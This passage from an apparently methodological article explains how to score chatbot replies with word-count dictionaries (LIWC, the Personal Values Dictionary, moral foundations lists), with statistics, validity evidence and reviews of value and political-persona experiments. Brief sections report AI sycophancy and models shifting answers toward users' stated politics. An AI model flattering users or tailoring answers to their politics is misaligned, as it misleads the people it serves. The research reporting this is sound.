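Security scores 2.5%, universalism 1.67% and self-direction 0.83%. Some studies multiply by 1,000 instead of 100, as Zhou and colleagues did with their LIWC counts. On that scale, security scores 25.

Another option is to ignore the words outside the dictionary and ask how the hits divide among the categories:

share = hits in the category / hits in all categories

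The shares are .50, .33 and .17. Simmons used this formula for moral foundations. With a weighted dictionary, such as the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, a weighted sum replaces the count:

weighted sum = the weights for the category, added up over every matching word in the reply

Suppose a weighted dictionary gave security weights of 0.8 to "danger", 0.6 to "safe", 0.4 to "caution" and 0.1 to each of the other three hits. The reply's weighted sum for security would be 2.1, and 0.3 of that would come from words mainly about something else. Weighted sums grow with length just as raw counts do, so they also need to be divided by the number of words or, as Simmons did, by the total across all categories.

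Finally, an ipsatised score compares each value with the reply's average for all the values:

ipsatised score = percentage for the category − mean percentage across all ten categories

The ten percentages add up to 5.0, so their mean is 0.5. Security scores 2.0, universalism 1.17, self-direction 0.33, and the other seven values −0.5 each.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe this last step a little differently, as subtracting the frequency of *all* value words in the text. Read literally, that means subtracting 5.0, which would give security a score of −2.5. The order of the values and the gaps between them within one reply stay the same, but comparisons across replies change because subtracting the total gives lower scores on all ten values to a reply with many value words of every kind. Subtracting the mean is the usual practice with Schwartz's questionnaires and the safer choice here,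 but a paper should state which method it used.

Now suppose the other model gives the same advice at greater length, with the same six hits in 300 words.

| Score | Words in the reply | Security | Universalism | Self-direction | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 120 or 300 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of hits | 120 or 300 | .50 | .33 | .17 | 0 |
| Percentage | 120 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
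| Percentage | 300 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Ipsatised score | 120 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| Ipsatised score | 300 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.13 | −0.2 |

The second model scores less than half as high on security as the first when security words are counted as a percentage of all words in the reply, but the two models score the same by raw count or by share of value words. Both results are correct, because the percentage measures how much of the whole reply is about security and the share only compares security with the other values mentioned.

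The ipsatised scores are easier to misread. Tradition rises from −0.5 to −0.2, although neither reply contains a single tradition word. A negative score means only that tradition came up less than the average value did, not that the model opposes it. Ipsatised scores always add up to zero and shares always add up to 1, so with either measure, more talk of security automatically lowers the other nine values. If replies high in security are low in stimulation, this constraint may be the only reason.

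The percentage is the best main score for comparing two models on a single value. Ipsatised scores and shares are more useful for describing a model's priorities among all ten values.

### Short replies and uneven lists

Dividing by the number of words doesn't fully solve the problem of length. *Text length and short texts* (Liimatta, 2024) gives the example of a five-word message with one first-person pronoun. Its rate is 200 per 1,000 words, which is ordinary for such a short message but would be very strange in a 1,000-word text. Liimatta also found that style varies with length on Reddit, where short comments were more casual and personal and longer ones were more informational. Chatbots may well do something similar, giving a verdict in a short reply and also discussing the risks in a long one.

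Liimatta's solution is to compare texts of the same length first, then look across lengths. With a few hundred replies, a researcher can approximate this by sorting them into length bands, such as 100 to 150 words, and comparing the models within each band. LIWC can also split texts into segments of a chosen size so that every score comes from about the same number of words, although segments from the same reply are not independent observations.

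Short replies also have too few hits for a stable score. Suppose 1% of a model's words are security words, scattered at random. About 30% of its 120-word replies will contain none, and about 12% will contain three or more, like the quarry reply. Scores will therefore range from 0% to 2.5% or more, even though the underlying rate stays at 1%. At 300 words, only about 5% of replies would contain no security words. Scores will vary even more in real text, where security words cluster because a writer who mentions danger once is likely to mention it again.

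The remedy is to combine replies, either by averaging their percentages or by pooling their text. If a 20-word reply and a 380-word reply each contain one security word, their percentages are 5% and 0.26%, which average 2.63%. Pooling the text gives two hits in 400 words, or 0.5%. A very short reply can dominate the average because every reply counts equally. Pooling weights replies by their length, so long ones dominate. Pooling the ten replies to each prompt and then averaging across prompts is a good compromise.

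Pooling also helps with shares, which are undefined for a reply with no hits because the formula divides zero by zero. Dropping those replies would leave only the ones that mention values, and giving each value a share of .10 would wrongly suggest that the reply expressed all the values equally. Shares are also unreliable for a reply with a single hit, since one stray "caution" gives security a share of 1.00. LIWC leaves a summary variable blank when a text is too short to support it, so an average Analytic score may cover only the longer replies. The number of replies without a score is worth reporting.

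Comparing different values within a reply is also difficult because their word lists differ in length. The PVD has 85 words for security and 140 for self-direction. If a program picked words at random from the whole dictionary, 8% would be security words and 13% self-direction words. Fischer and colleagues used 10% as the chance level for every value, which slightly favors values with longer lists over those with shorter ones.

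It is better to compare different models' scores for the same value, such as security, on the same prompts. These scores use the same word list, so its length cancels out. Dividing each score by the length of its list doesn't work well, because one common word can produce more hits than fifty rare ones. "Society" and "social", for example, were among the most frequent hits in the replies Fischer and colleagues collected.

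### Testing whether two models differ

The researcher has 600 replies from each model but shouldn't treat them as independent observations in a significance test, because ten replies to the quarry question will all tend to mention drowning. Those ten replies are good evidence of how the model answers the quarry question, but much weaker evidence of how it answers questions in general.

Survey statisticians measure the damage with the *design effect*, which Didenko and colleagues apply to language models:

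design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (replies per prompt − 1)

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. If it is .5, ten replies per prompt give a design effect of 5.5, and the 600 replies carry as much information as about 109 independent ones. A test that ignores this correlation will produce a standard error less than half the correct size and can easily make a chance difference look statistically significant. The understatement can be even larger, as when Miller corrected for groups of related questions in a reading test and the standard error tripled.

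The simplest fix is to average the replies to each prompt and treat the 60 averages as the data. Since both models answered the same prompts, the researcher can go further and subtract one model's average from the other's, prompt by prompt:

standard error = standard deviation of the 60 differences / √60

Pairing the two models' replies by prompt removes the variation that comes from some questions inviting more talk of security than others. If the two models' averages have equal variance and correlate at .5, pairing them halves the variance of the comparison. If some of the 60 prompts are rewordings of one another, each group of rewordings should count as one unit.

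Researchers who keep every reply in the analysis can use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation among replies to the same prompt, or a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The bootstrap must draw whole prompts with all their replies, as the free Python library *evalci* (2026) does. Accounting for this correlation can change a study's conclusions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry, had models answer 116 survey questions for up to 2,700 biographies. When it clustered the errors by question and biography, the large effects of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age did not.

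Didenko and colleagues give about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for these methods, so 60 prompts is just enough and 15 is too few, however many times the researcher repeats each one. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters, because the usual confidence intervals become unreliable even when they account for clustering.

A claim about *kinds* of model is harder to support. A test of whether open-weight models talk about security more than closed ones has to treat each model as one observation, so 12 models give only 12 observations. Didenko and colleagues warn that with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time may give one 8% to 12% of the time.

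### Testing a hundred categories at once

So far the researcher has tested one value, chosen in advance, but LIWC makes it easy to test every category. Even if two models were identical, comparing them on 100 categories at the usual .05 level would produce about five significant differences by chance, and a paper could wrongly report these as differences in style.

The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common method, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 categories and a significance level of .05, a difference is significant only if its p-value is below .0005. Kleinberg and colleagues used this correction when they tested all 117 LIWC-22 variables. Holm's method is slightly more lenient but protects equally well against making any false findings. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/100, the next with .05/99 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

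The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all findings, here to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most .05 × rank / 100, and accepts that one and all those ranked before it. If the five smallest p-values are .0001, .0004, .0009, .0015 and .0020, and the rest are above .05, Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first two. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all five, because the fifth is below .05 × 5 / 100 = .0025. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first look at how two models' styles differ, but Holm is better if a single false claim would be a serious problem.

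Any correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test the researcher ran, including unreported ones. For example, comparing five models in pairs on 100 categories takes 1,000 tests. A cleaner approach is to search for differences on half of the prompts, then test only the promising categories on the other half.

Even after correction, five significant categories may reflect a single difference in word use. LIWC's categories overlap, so a model that writes "angry" more often can score higher on anger, negative emotion and emotion because of that one word. Listing the words that produced each difference will usually show whether this has happened.

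## How well the scores track human writers

Even if the quarry comparison holds up after these corrections and one chatbot does use more security words than the other, a significance test can't show whether writers who use more security words care more about security. Psychologists can check this for human writers by asking people what they value and comparing the answers with word counts from their writing.

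### The PVD against a values questionnaire

Ponizovskiy and colleagues ran this check on two groups who had filled in the Schwartz Value Survey: 1,339 Facebook users with at least 200 words of status updates each, and the 767 people who had written essays about their values and their past week. They ipsatised both the word counts and the questionnaire answers, then correlated the two scores for each value.

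On Facebook, six of the ten correlations were statistically significant, ranging from .10 to .16. In the essays, seven were significant, ranging from .12 to .31. The correlations were probably stronger in the essays because half of the writing was a response to a direct question about values.

The scores for power, security and conformity failed to track what writers said they valued in both groups. For security, the value in the quarry example, the correlations were .02 and .00, so the number of security words did not predict how much the writers said they valued security. It predicted self-direction slightly better (.14 and .11), even though self-direction is on the other side of Schwartz's circle. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that some values are unpopular to express, so writing about power or security is a sign of independence. That is plausible for power, but less so for security,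 because few people are embarrassed to want to be safe. They also proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

They also tested whether the word counts put each person's ten values in the right order. The match averaged .41 in the essays and .33 on Facebook. But most people rank the values roughly the same way, so a guess based on the average person would also do fairly well. With that shared pattern removed, the match fell to .20 and .10. In another study, people who knew someone well scored .66 on the same measure.

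In a preliminary test on the essays, accounting for words such as "not" and "very" lowered the average correlation from .16 to .14.

### Life stories and the value circle

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) used the PVD to score stories from three studies of psychology students in New Zealand. Three of these researchers later scored ChatGPT's text with the same dictionary. In the first study, 106 students described a positive experience and a great challenge, in about 490 words for both. In the second, 152 students described seven memories central to their lives, in about 2,000 words. In the third, 150 students made up stories about four ambiguous pictures, including a boxer and a nightclub scene, in about 300 words.

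With raw counts, the average correlations with the students' questionnaire scores were .07, .12 and .01. When the researchers ipsatised both measures, the averages were .02, .09 and .00.

The table compares the results for each value. The last column averages the two studies of life stories, giving the larger one more weight.

| Value | Facebook posts | Essays | Life stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | .11 | .23 | .07 |
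| Stimulation | .11 | .12 | .15 |
| Hedonism | .10 | .22 | .08 |
| Achievement | .10 | .17 | .11 |
| Power | −.04 | −.02 | .13 |
| Security | .02 | .00 | .01 |
| Conformity | −.05 | .07 | .05 |
| Tradition | .16 | .31 | .11 |
| Benevolence | .07 | .18 | .12 |
| Universalism | .14 | .29 | .19 |

Scores for universalism and tradition track writers' values best. The correlation for security is close to zero in every comparison, which is a problem for the quarry study. The security word list may still measure how much of a text is about danger and safety, but these results give no evidence that it measures how much the writer values security.

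The pattern of values in the stories also only partly matched Schwartz's circle. For each study, the researchers drew a map that placed two values close together if the same students tended to use words for both. Power and achievement should be neighbours, but in the first study they were at nearly opposite ends of one dimension. In the second, power was near benevolence, which should oppose it. In the third, security and conformity, also neighbours in the theory, were at opposite ends. A broad contrast between personal and social values was still visible. Both of Schwartz's main conflicts had appeared in the much larger collections used to validate the PVD, though some values were out of place there too.

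Fischer and colleagues think the reason may be that stories describe particular situations, while questionnaires cover life in general. Someone can pursue achievement at work and benevolence at home, and a story about a family business may contain plenty of both. The task also affects which values come up. Asking people about a great challenge prompts them to use achievement words, and achievement was among the three most frequent values in all three sets of stories, although the students never rated it that highly.

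### LIWC, values and personality

LIWC's record with values is similar. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Chen and colleagues scored the 1,000 most recent Reddit contributions of each of 799 users, who had also completed a short values questionnaire. No single LIWC category correlated above .18 with any value. Together, the categories explained 14% to 18% of the variation in the questionnaire scores, but a regression that uses many categories at once also fits chance patterns. An ordinary regression with 60 meaningless categories would explain about 7.5% of the variation among 799 people.

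There is far more evidence on the Big Five personality traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Koutsoumpis, Oostrom and colleagues (2022), in *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, combined data from 31 samples, totalling 85,724 people and covering 52 LIWC categories. Their supplement lists the strongest correlation for each trait. The last column shows the estimated correlation if the personality questionnaires were perfectly reliable.

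| Trait | Strongest LIWC category | Correlation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Words of more than six letters | .09 | .11 |
| Conscientiousness | Negative emotion | −.10 | −.12 |
| Extraversion | Social words | .07 | .08 |
| Agreeableness | Anger | −.11 | −.14 |
| Emotional stability | Negative emotion | −.11 | −.12 |

Word use correlates with personality in directions that make sense. Agreeable people use fewer angry words, and extraverts write more about other people. But the correlations are tiny, and all 52 LIWC categories together explained only 5.1% of the variation in self-reported personality on average. The correlations were mostly stronger in longer texts.

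Word counts matched other people's impressions of the writer much better than they matched writers' descriptions of themselves. The strongest correlations with observers' ratings ranged from .18 to .39, and the categories together explained 38.5% of the variation. Only five studies had such ratings, so these figures are less certain.

### Describing depression without predicting it

A dictionary can help describe a group even if it adds little to a prediction. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (Yeh, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested both uses on five collections of English and Chinese speech from people with and without signs of depression. Ryan Boyd of the LIWC-22 team is a co-author.

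They first trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a recording or transcript. Then they added each person's LIWC scores. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives both groups equal weight. Adding the LIWC scores raised macro-F1 by .002 in one setup and lowered it by .008 in another.

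As a further check, the researchers replaced each participant's LIWC scores with someone else's. The real scores did .008 better than the swapped ones in the first setup and .001 worse in the second. Swapping the transcript embeddings in the same way lowered performance by .082, so the test could detect a larger effect. With only five collections, though, the main statistical test couldn't have reached the usual .05 level whatever the results. The study found no stable benefit from LIWC, but it can't rule out a small one.

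LIWC was more useful for describing how the groups spoke. In both English collections, depressed participants tended to use more words about negative emotion, the body, and risk or death. A reader can understand and check that description, which is hard to do with a list of embedding values.

The three Chinese collections showed a less consistent pattern. Yeh and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference between languages, because the interviews, diagnoses and dictionaries differed too. LIWC recognised about 96% of the words in the English collections but 72% to 83% in the Chinese ones. One Chinese collection also had very short transcripts, with a median of 68 tokens, and the average participant scored zero on 43% of the categories.

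The study found no stable link between depression and talking about oneself, despite the earlier findings on "I" and "me". It suggests that interviews may limit how much people talk about themselves, unlike diaries or social media posts.

### What a correlation of .15 permits

A correlation of .15 is typical of the better results for single categories. At that level, word counts account for about 2% of the differences between people's questionnaire scores.

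A correlation this small is almost useless for judging an individual. Suppose we pick two Facebook users at random and guess that the one who uses more universalism words values universalism more. If the scores follow a bell curve, we would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even with the PVD's highest correlation, .31, we would be right only 60% of the time.

Comparing groups is more promising because individual quirks average out. Suppose two groups differ by half a standard deviation on a values questionnaire. With a correlation of .15, we should expect their word counts to differ by only .075 standard deviations, and a study would need about 2,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories could recruit that many people, but a researcher might already have social media posts from that many. Ponizovskiy and colleagues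 argue that, for the PVD, small correlations can support solid estimates of group differences, given enough text.

Differences between groups of writers support the scores only if the groups don't also differ in what they have reason to write about. A larger sample won't fix this and can make a misleading difference look very certain. In the PVD's own tests, women used more benevolence words and fewer power words than men, which matches survey findings. But they used fewer universalism words, although women usually rate universalism higher in surveys. American Democratic manifestos contained fewer self-direction words than Republican ones, although surveys tend to link self-direction with the left. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that Republicans write about freedom as a tradition they want to preserve.

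### Is the questionnaire the right yardstick?

Defenders of dictionaries reply that a weak correlation with a questionnaire may be partly due to flaws in the questionnaire, because people want to look good and don't always know themselves well. Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that writing is behaviour, so word counts can reveal something that self-reports miss. Behaviour also has many causes besides values, so even a perfect record of it wouldn't match a questionnaire exactly. Fischer and colleagues add that there is no agreed "ground truth" about a person's values to test either measure against.

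This is a fair reason not to expect correlations near 1, but it doesn't explain why they are so close to 0. Close acquaintances also have imperfect knowledge, yet their ratings match people's self-reports far better than word counts do, which couldn't happen if the questionnaires were mostly noise.

The reply also means that a dictionary needs some other test. Ponizovskiy and colleagues point out that PVD scores correlate with the LIWC categories they should resemble, such as security with risk (.32) and tradition with religion (.79). These correlations show that the lists pick up similar subjects, but they can't show that the writer cares about them, because both scores come from counting words in the same text.

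### Why the evidence doesn't carry over to models

All these correlations describe differences between people, whose concerns can affect both their questionnaire answers and what they write about. A model's word counts may have different causes, such as the prompt, the training data or a company's preferred style. Even if the human correlations applied to models, comparing two chatbots would be like comparing two people, not two large groups, however many replies each chatbot wrote.

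Models may also vary less than people do. If a value varied half as much among models as among people, and everything else that affects word use varied just as much, a correlation of .15 would fall to about .08. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real people and asked them to write as those people would. In both English and Chinese, the models' texts varied less in length than the human texts and mentioned fewer specific names, places and dates. More information about each person brought the content of the English texts closer to the human originals but didn't remove the differences in style. A chatbot writing as itself could behave differently, but its training also favours a particular way of writing. Its use of "I", for instance, may reflect that training rather than anything like emotional stability.

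The human test is also hard to repeat on a model because its self-reports are not stable. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the two rankings of the 25 models were unrelated (a correlation of −.07). Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' answers to two values questionnaires with the probabilities the models gave to different replies to real users' questions. The two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly (an average correlation of .74), but these rankings agreed much less with the ranking from the reply probabilities (about .3). People's questionnaire answers did help predict which of the same replies they felt were close to their own thinking.

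*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When models answered a detailed questionnaire and did the task in the same session, their self-reports predicted their behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. In separate sessions, self-reports no longer predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but still predicted a measure of honesty. A self-report might therefore serve as a check for some traits. But the quarry study starts a new conversation for every question, which makes prediction harder, and the result for honesty may not hold for security.

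Most chatbot text is written on request, so the closest human comparison is probably the picture stories, where the researchers chose the subject and the average correlation was .01. Stories differ from advice in other ways, but a chatbot answering a question about swimming in a quarry has even less choice of subject than a person writing a story about a picture. Asking a chatbot for an essay about its values wouldn't solve the problem, because the essay would be another self-report.

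Researchers could also test a dictionary by giving a model a persona with known values and seeing whether its word counts change. Song and colleagues found that demographic personas shifted models' questionnaire answers in ways that resembled real differences between people, but produced no such shifts in the probabilities of replies to everyday questions. A persona may therefore change what a model reports about itself but leave its ordinary advice much the same. Before relying on this test, researchers would need people to read the replies and confirm that the persona had changed them.

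## Two experiments with value and moral dictionaries on model output

Two early experiments varied what models wrote about and checked whether the word counts changed accordingly. In April 2023, Fischer and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write about each of Schwartz's values and scored the replies with the PVD. In a 2022 study, revised in 2023, Simmons had older models argue as a liberal or as a conservative and scored the results with the moral foundations dictionaries. The models are long out of date, but people scoring chatbot replies today face the same design problems.

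### Asking ChatGPT to elaborate on a value

The prompts came from a 57-item questionnaire in which each item describes what matters to someone, such as forming their own views. The questionnaire splits Schwartz's ten values into 19 narrower ones, so that security becomes personal security and societal security. Fischer and colleagues put "Elaborate on:" in front of each item and sent it to gpt-3.5-turbo five times, which gave 285 replies. They did the same with short definitions of the 19 values and then with just their names, for another 95 replies each. The published results cover 17 of the 19 values.

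For each narrow value, the researchers added up the PVD words in all the replies and checked whether the matching value had the most. With the questionnaire items, it did in 17 of 17 cases, which they call a 100% hit rate, counting each correct match, rather than each word, as a hit. With the definitions it did in 16 cases, and with the names in 14. On average, about 42% of the value words in the replies belonged to the matching value, compared with the 10% expected if value words were spread evenly over the ten values.

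Luck can't explain 17 successes out of 17, but some were much narrower than others. The supplement prints the same table of counts twice, the second time with a caption about value names, but the totals match those the paper reports for the questionnaire items. The 15 replies about personal security contained 624 value words, of which 205 (.33) were security words and 111 were universalism words, the next most common kind. The 15 replies about interpersonal conformity (not upsetting other people) contained 79 conformity words and 67 universalism words. That margin is less than one word per reply, and another run could easily reverse it.

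Fischer and colleagues also checked the reverse, which prompts produced the most words for each value, and again report 100% for the items. This holds for the ten broad values but not for all 17 narrow ones, because replies about being a dependable friend contained 82 conformity words, more than the 79 in replies about interpersonal conformity.

One of the published shares for the definitions also looks wrong. The paper gives .38 for the caring form of benevolence, but only 24 of the 165 value words in those replies were benevolence words, which is .15. The .38 is the share for universalism, which had more words than benevolence in those replies. Correcting the error would lower the average for definitions from .41 to .40.

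### What share would chance produce?

The chance level of .10 doesn't account for some values being easier to mention than others. Of the 8,509 value words in the replies to the questionnaire items, 16% were universalism words and only 4% were tradition words. List length doesn't explain the difference, since the PVD has 103 words for universalism and 109 for tradition. A 10% share of a reply's value words is therefore unusually high for tradition but not for universalism.

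These overall percentages are also an imperfect baseline, because they include the replies to matching prompts, and universalism had three sets of prompts while tradition had one. A fairer baseline is the replies to prompts about other values, which show how often a value's words appear when the prompt didn't ask about it. The table gives both shares, recalculated from the published counts.

| Value | Share of value words when the prompt is about this value | Share when the prompt is about another value | Ratio |
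|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 46% | 11.9% | 3.9 |
| Universalism | 44% | 10.0% | 4.3 |
| Achievement | 37% | 8.0% | 4.6 |
| Power | 40% | 6.6% | 6.0 |
| Conformity | 39% | 6.2% | 6.2 |
| Benevolence | 55% | 7.7% | 7.1 |
| Stimulation | 41% | 5.5% | 7.4 |
| Security | 38% | 4.1% | 9.2 |
| Hedonism | 39% | 3.6% | 11.0 |
| Tradition | 36% | 1.4% | 25.0 |

The main finding still holds, since every value's words are at least 3.9 times as common in replies to prompts about that value as in off-topic replies. But the values rank very differently when the baseline is the off-topic replies instead of .10. Tradition goes from looking like the PVD's weakest value to being by far its best, because its words hardly ever appear unless the prompt is about tradition. Self-direction looks like one of the best against .10, but self-direction words such as "individual" appear in replies about almost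 anything.

The baseline also matters for the question in the paper's title, whether ChatGPT has a value bias. Universalism and self-direction words were the most common in the replies to the items, which could suggest a liberal slant. Fischer and colleagues thought it more likely that ChatGPT reflects what people care about, because words for the values that people rate highly in surveys also appeared most often. This relationship was based on ten data points and was statistically significant for the questionnaire items but not for the definitions or the names.

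Much of the apparent slant could instead come from the word lists and ordinary English, an explanation that fits at least as well. Some lists contain more common English words than others. The researchers allowed for this using the median frequency of the words on each list, but a list's hits come mostly from its few most common words. A list's total frequency on the web can be calculated by multiplying the average frequency of its words, which the supplement also gives, by the number of words. If ChatGPT used value words as often as they appear on the web, 17% of them would be self-direction words, 11% universalism words and 5% tradition words. Across the ten values, these web shares correlate .86 with the off-topic shares in the table. Ten data points can't settle the matter, though, and people may well talk more about the things they value.

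### A value circle with one good dimension

Fischer and colleagues also tested whether the replies reproduced Schwartz's circle. They drew the same kind of map as in the study of life stories, rotated it to fit the theory as closely as possible and measured the fit with Tucker's phi, which equals 1 for a perfect match. Researchers usually want a value of at least .85.

For the whole map, phi was between .92 and .93 with all three kinds of prompt. When the two dimensions were taken separately, phi was .83 to .92 for the first but only .41 to .53 for the second, even after a rotation designed to help. In the largest error, universalism moved next to security and conformity, which belong to a different part of the circle.

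A likely cause is the frequent words "society" and "social", which the PVD counts as universalism. An explanation of why people should obey rules will probably mention society, even if it shows no concern for the welfare of all people and nature. The 15 replies about following rules contained 105 universalism words, compared with 35 in the 30 replies about self-direction. The model may also be part of the cause. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, found that language models came close to the human pattern of values with one way of prompting but not with others.

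The PVD did worse when the researchers ran it on the questionnaire items. Only 9 of the 14 value words in the security items counted towards security. "Protect" counted as universalism and "avoid" as conformity. In the tradition items, 3 of the 5 value words counted towards tradition, and the achievement items contained only one achievement word in total. A map of these counts did not resemble the circle, but there were too few words to expect it to.

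The PVD did much better on the answers than on the questions, mostly because there was more text to score. Each reply had about 33 value words, and the researchers pooled 15 replies for each narrow value, so each success was based on about 500 value words. The experiment is good evidence that the PVD can identify the subject of a large amount of text, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a single reply.

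It also doesn't show which values ChatGPT holds. The model was given a value in the prompt and told to elaborate, so a model with no leanings would have produced the same result by staying on topic. The researchers describe the main result as fidelity, meaning that the value content of the prompt carried through to the reply.

### Arguing as a liberal or a conservative

Simmons gave the models more choice. Each prompt began with a short account of someone's behaviour, taken from one of two collections, Moral Stories (2,000 scenarios) and ETHICS (1,000). It then asked the model to argue, "as a liberal" or "as a conservative", that the behaviour was moral or that it was immoral. Two identities and two verdicts for each of 3,000 scenarios make 12,000 prompts. Meta's OPT-30B and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families each completed every prompt once, in about 50 words.

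The prompt fixed the verdict, so the models could choose only the reasons. Someone explaining why skipping a family funeral is wrong can appeal to care (it hurts the widow) or to loyalty (it betrays the family). The dictionaries are supposed to detect this kind of choice.

The effect of identity on each foundation is that foundation's share of the moral words in the liberal reply minus its share in the conservative reply for the same scenario and verdict. If care words make up 50% of the moral words in the liberal reply and 30% in the conservative one, the effect for care is 20 percentage points. Moral foundations theory predicts positive effects for care and fairness and negative effects for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

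Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 average effects. Forty-nine were in the predicted direction, and the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

The 49 correct directions out of 60 are weaker evidence than 49 independent successes would be. All three dictionaries scored the same replies, so an oddity in the text could affect all three. The five shares also have to add up to 1. If a liberal identity only added care words, care's share would rise and the other four would fall, so four of the five effects, all except fairness, would match the theory. Across four models and three dictionaries, that would give 48 correct directions out of 60.

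In OPT-30B and the GPT-3 model, the liberal identity had its largest effect on fairness and the conservative identity on sanctity. In the GPT-3.5 models, the largest effects were on care and authority. So the liberal identity did not simply add care words in every model. Counts per 100 words for each foundation would have made this easier to see.

The best feature of the design is the pairing, a control that Fischer and colleagues did not have. Both prompts in a pair contain the same scenario, so if the scenario mentions a betrayal, both replies can repeat the word. The prompts differ only in identity, so any consistent difference between the replies must come from that.

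The experiment shows that these models could produce the moral vocabulary that the theory assigns to each side. It doesn't show which side a model leans towards when the prompt names neither, because every prompt in the main experiment included an identity. It also doesn't show that the models imitated real liberals and conservatives well. In Frimer's tests on human text, the predicted differences appeared only 30% of the time. The two sets of comparisons aren't equivalent, but a model that shows the predicted difference in 82% of cases may be repeating a stereotype, or even the theory, both of which are easy to find in its training data.

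Simmons did compare one of the GPT-3.5 models with people, in a separate test that didn't involve political identities. It used 170 everyday situations, for each of which several people had written moral rules. The model's mix of foundations was generally further from the human average than a typical individual's was. In another test, the model used more care words when the scenario was about care, and the same pattern held for the other four foundations. This resembles the ChatGPT result and has the same weakness, since a scenario about care is likely to supply care words.

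Simmons also asked whether larger models follow the theory more closely. Model size correlated with the strength of the predicted pattern at .69 among five OPT models and at .23 among four GPT-3 models. With so few models, neither correlation is strong evidence.

### Do the three dictionaries agree?

Simmons's five prompt wordings, such as "here's why this is acceptable behavior", are a good test of whether the dictionaries agree. The table shows how many of the five wordings produced a difference in the predicted direction.

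| Foundation | Version 1 | Version 2 | Extended dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Authority | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fairness | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Sanctity | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Loyalty | 0 | 3 | 5, counting any ties |

(The paper attributes two conflicting loyalty results to version 1. The second, 3 out of 5, appears to belong to version 2.)

The results for care and authority are as solid as this method can make them, but the loyalty result depends on the dictionary. Under every wording, the liberal replies had a larger share of loyalty words with version 1, contrary to the theory, and a smaller or equal share with the extended dictionary. Someone who used only one of these dictionaries would have found a consistent result and had no reason to doubt it.

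Averaging the three dictionaries, as Simmons did when looking at model size, hides this conflict. The two opposite results partly cancel, so the average looks like a small effect when in fact the dictionaries count different words as loyalty language. It is better to report each dictionary separately and to draw no conclusion about a foundation when their results conflict. The next step is to list the words that caused the conflict.

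Agreement between dictionaries is less informative than disagreement, because the dictionaries share many words and therefore share mistakes. If a prompt contains "harm" and the replies repeat it, any dictionary that lists "harm" under care will give a high care score, and agreement between these dictionaries doesn't make the score more meaningful. As with the word list itself, a researcher should choose the main dictionary before scoring anything.

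### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated either experiment exactly on models from 2025 or 2026, but several studies cover some of the same questions with other methods.

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found the same general pattern as Simmons. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and a Qwen3 model 500 invented personas and asked who was to blame in 131 personal conflicts from Reddit. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones on care and fairness. The study measured the moral foundations with rating scales rather than word counts, so the pattern doesn't depend on the dictionaries.

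*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025) reports much less positive results. Models with political personas answered inconsistently when Münker repeated the same test, and their answers correlated only weakly with those of real people. Conservative personas matched real conservatives especially poorly. The two studies are compatible, because a persona can shift a model's answers in the direction the theory predicts without making them resemble the answers of the people it is supposed to represent.

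*Framing the Narrative* provides the newest evidence, from ten models including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Its prompts described the user's politics without asking the model to play a role, and answers still moved towards the user's side. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.68 points for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 1.48 for the most easily swayed open-weight model. So an identity in the prompt still affects answers in late 2026, even when the model isn't asked to adopt it. The study measured political positions, so it can't show whether the models' moral vocabulary also changes.

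Kirgis (2025), *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, comes closest to using a moral dictionary on newer models. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, with no political identity in the prompt, and invited them to explain each rating. The analysis was related to word counting but based on embeddings. It used vice and virtue words to define a scale for each foundation and measured how close the words in each explanation came to it. Models from xAI used less care and fairness language than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the ratings showed a similar pattern. All the models saw the same scenarios, so repetition of the prompt can't easily account for differences between them. But the models wrote each explanation to justify a rating they had just given, so the two measures were bound to agree to some extent.

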